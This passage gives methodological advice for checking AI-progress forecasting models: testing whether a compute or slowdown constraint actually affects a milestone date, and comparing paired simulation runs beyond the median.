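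A modeller can test whether the milestone comes too early for the limit to affect it by raising the effective compute it requires by one or two orders of magnitude, which moves it later. If the versions with and without the limit now give different dates, the original milestone came before the limit took effect and the unchanged date was correct. If the dates still agree when the milestone arrives years after the limit begins, the modeller should suspect that the model is missing a connection between the limit and the milestone, or that it includes a very strong substitute for the limited input.

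This test can fail on a superexponential curve, because even raising the required horizon to 1,200 years doesn't push the milestone past December 2028. Moving the limit earlier works better. If all progress in the typical superexponential run had slowed to half speed from January 2026, the one-month horizon would have arrived 18 months later, not counting any help from AI. So a slowdown can delay the milestone, but the one in the model began too late to affect it.

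The median date can stay the same when other parts of the distribution change, so the modeller should compare the date in each run with and without the constraint. Both versions should use the same random draws, so that only the constraint differs, and the modeller should record how far each date moves. If no date moves, the unchanged median is an accurate summary. If only the latest dates move, the constraint matters when progress is slow, and the 90th percentile will change. If many dates move earlier and many move later, the median can stay the same even though the constraint matters a great deal. The comparison should also include the share of runs that never reach the milestone.
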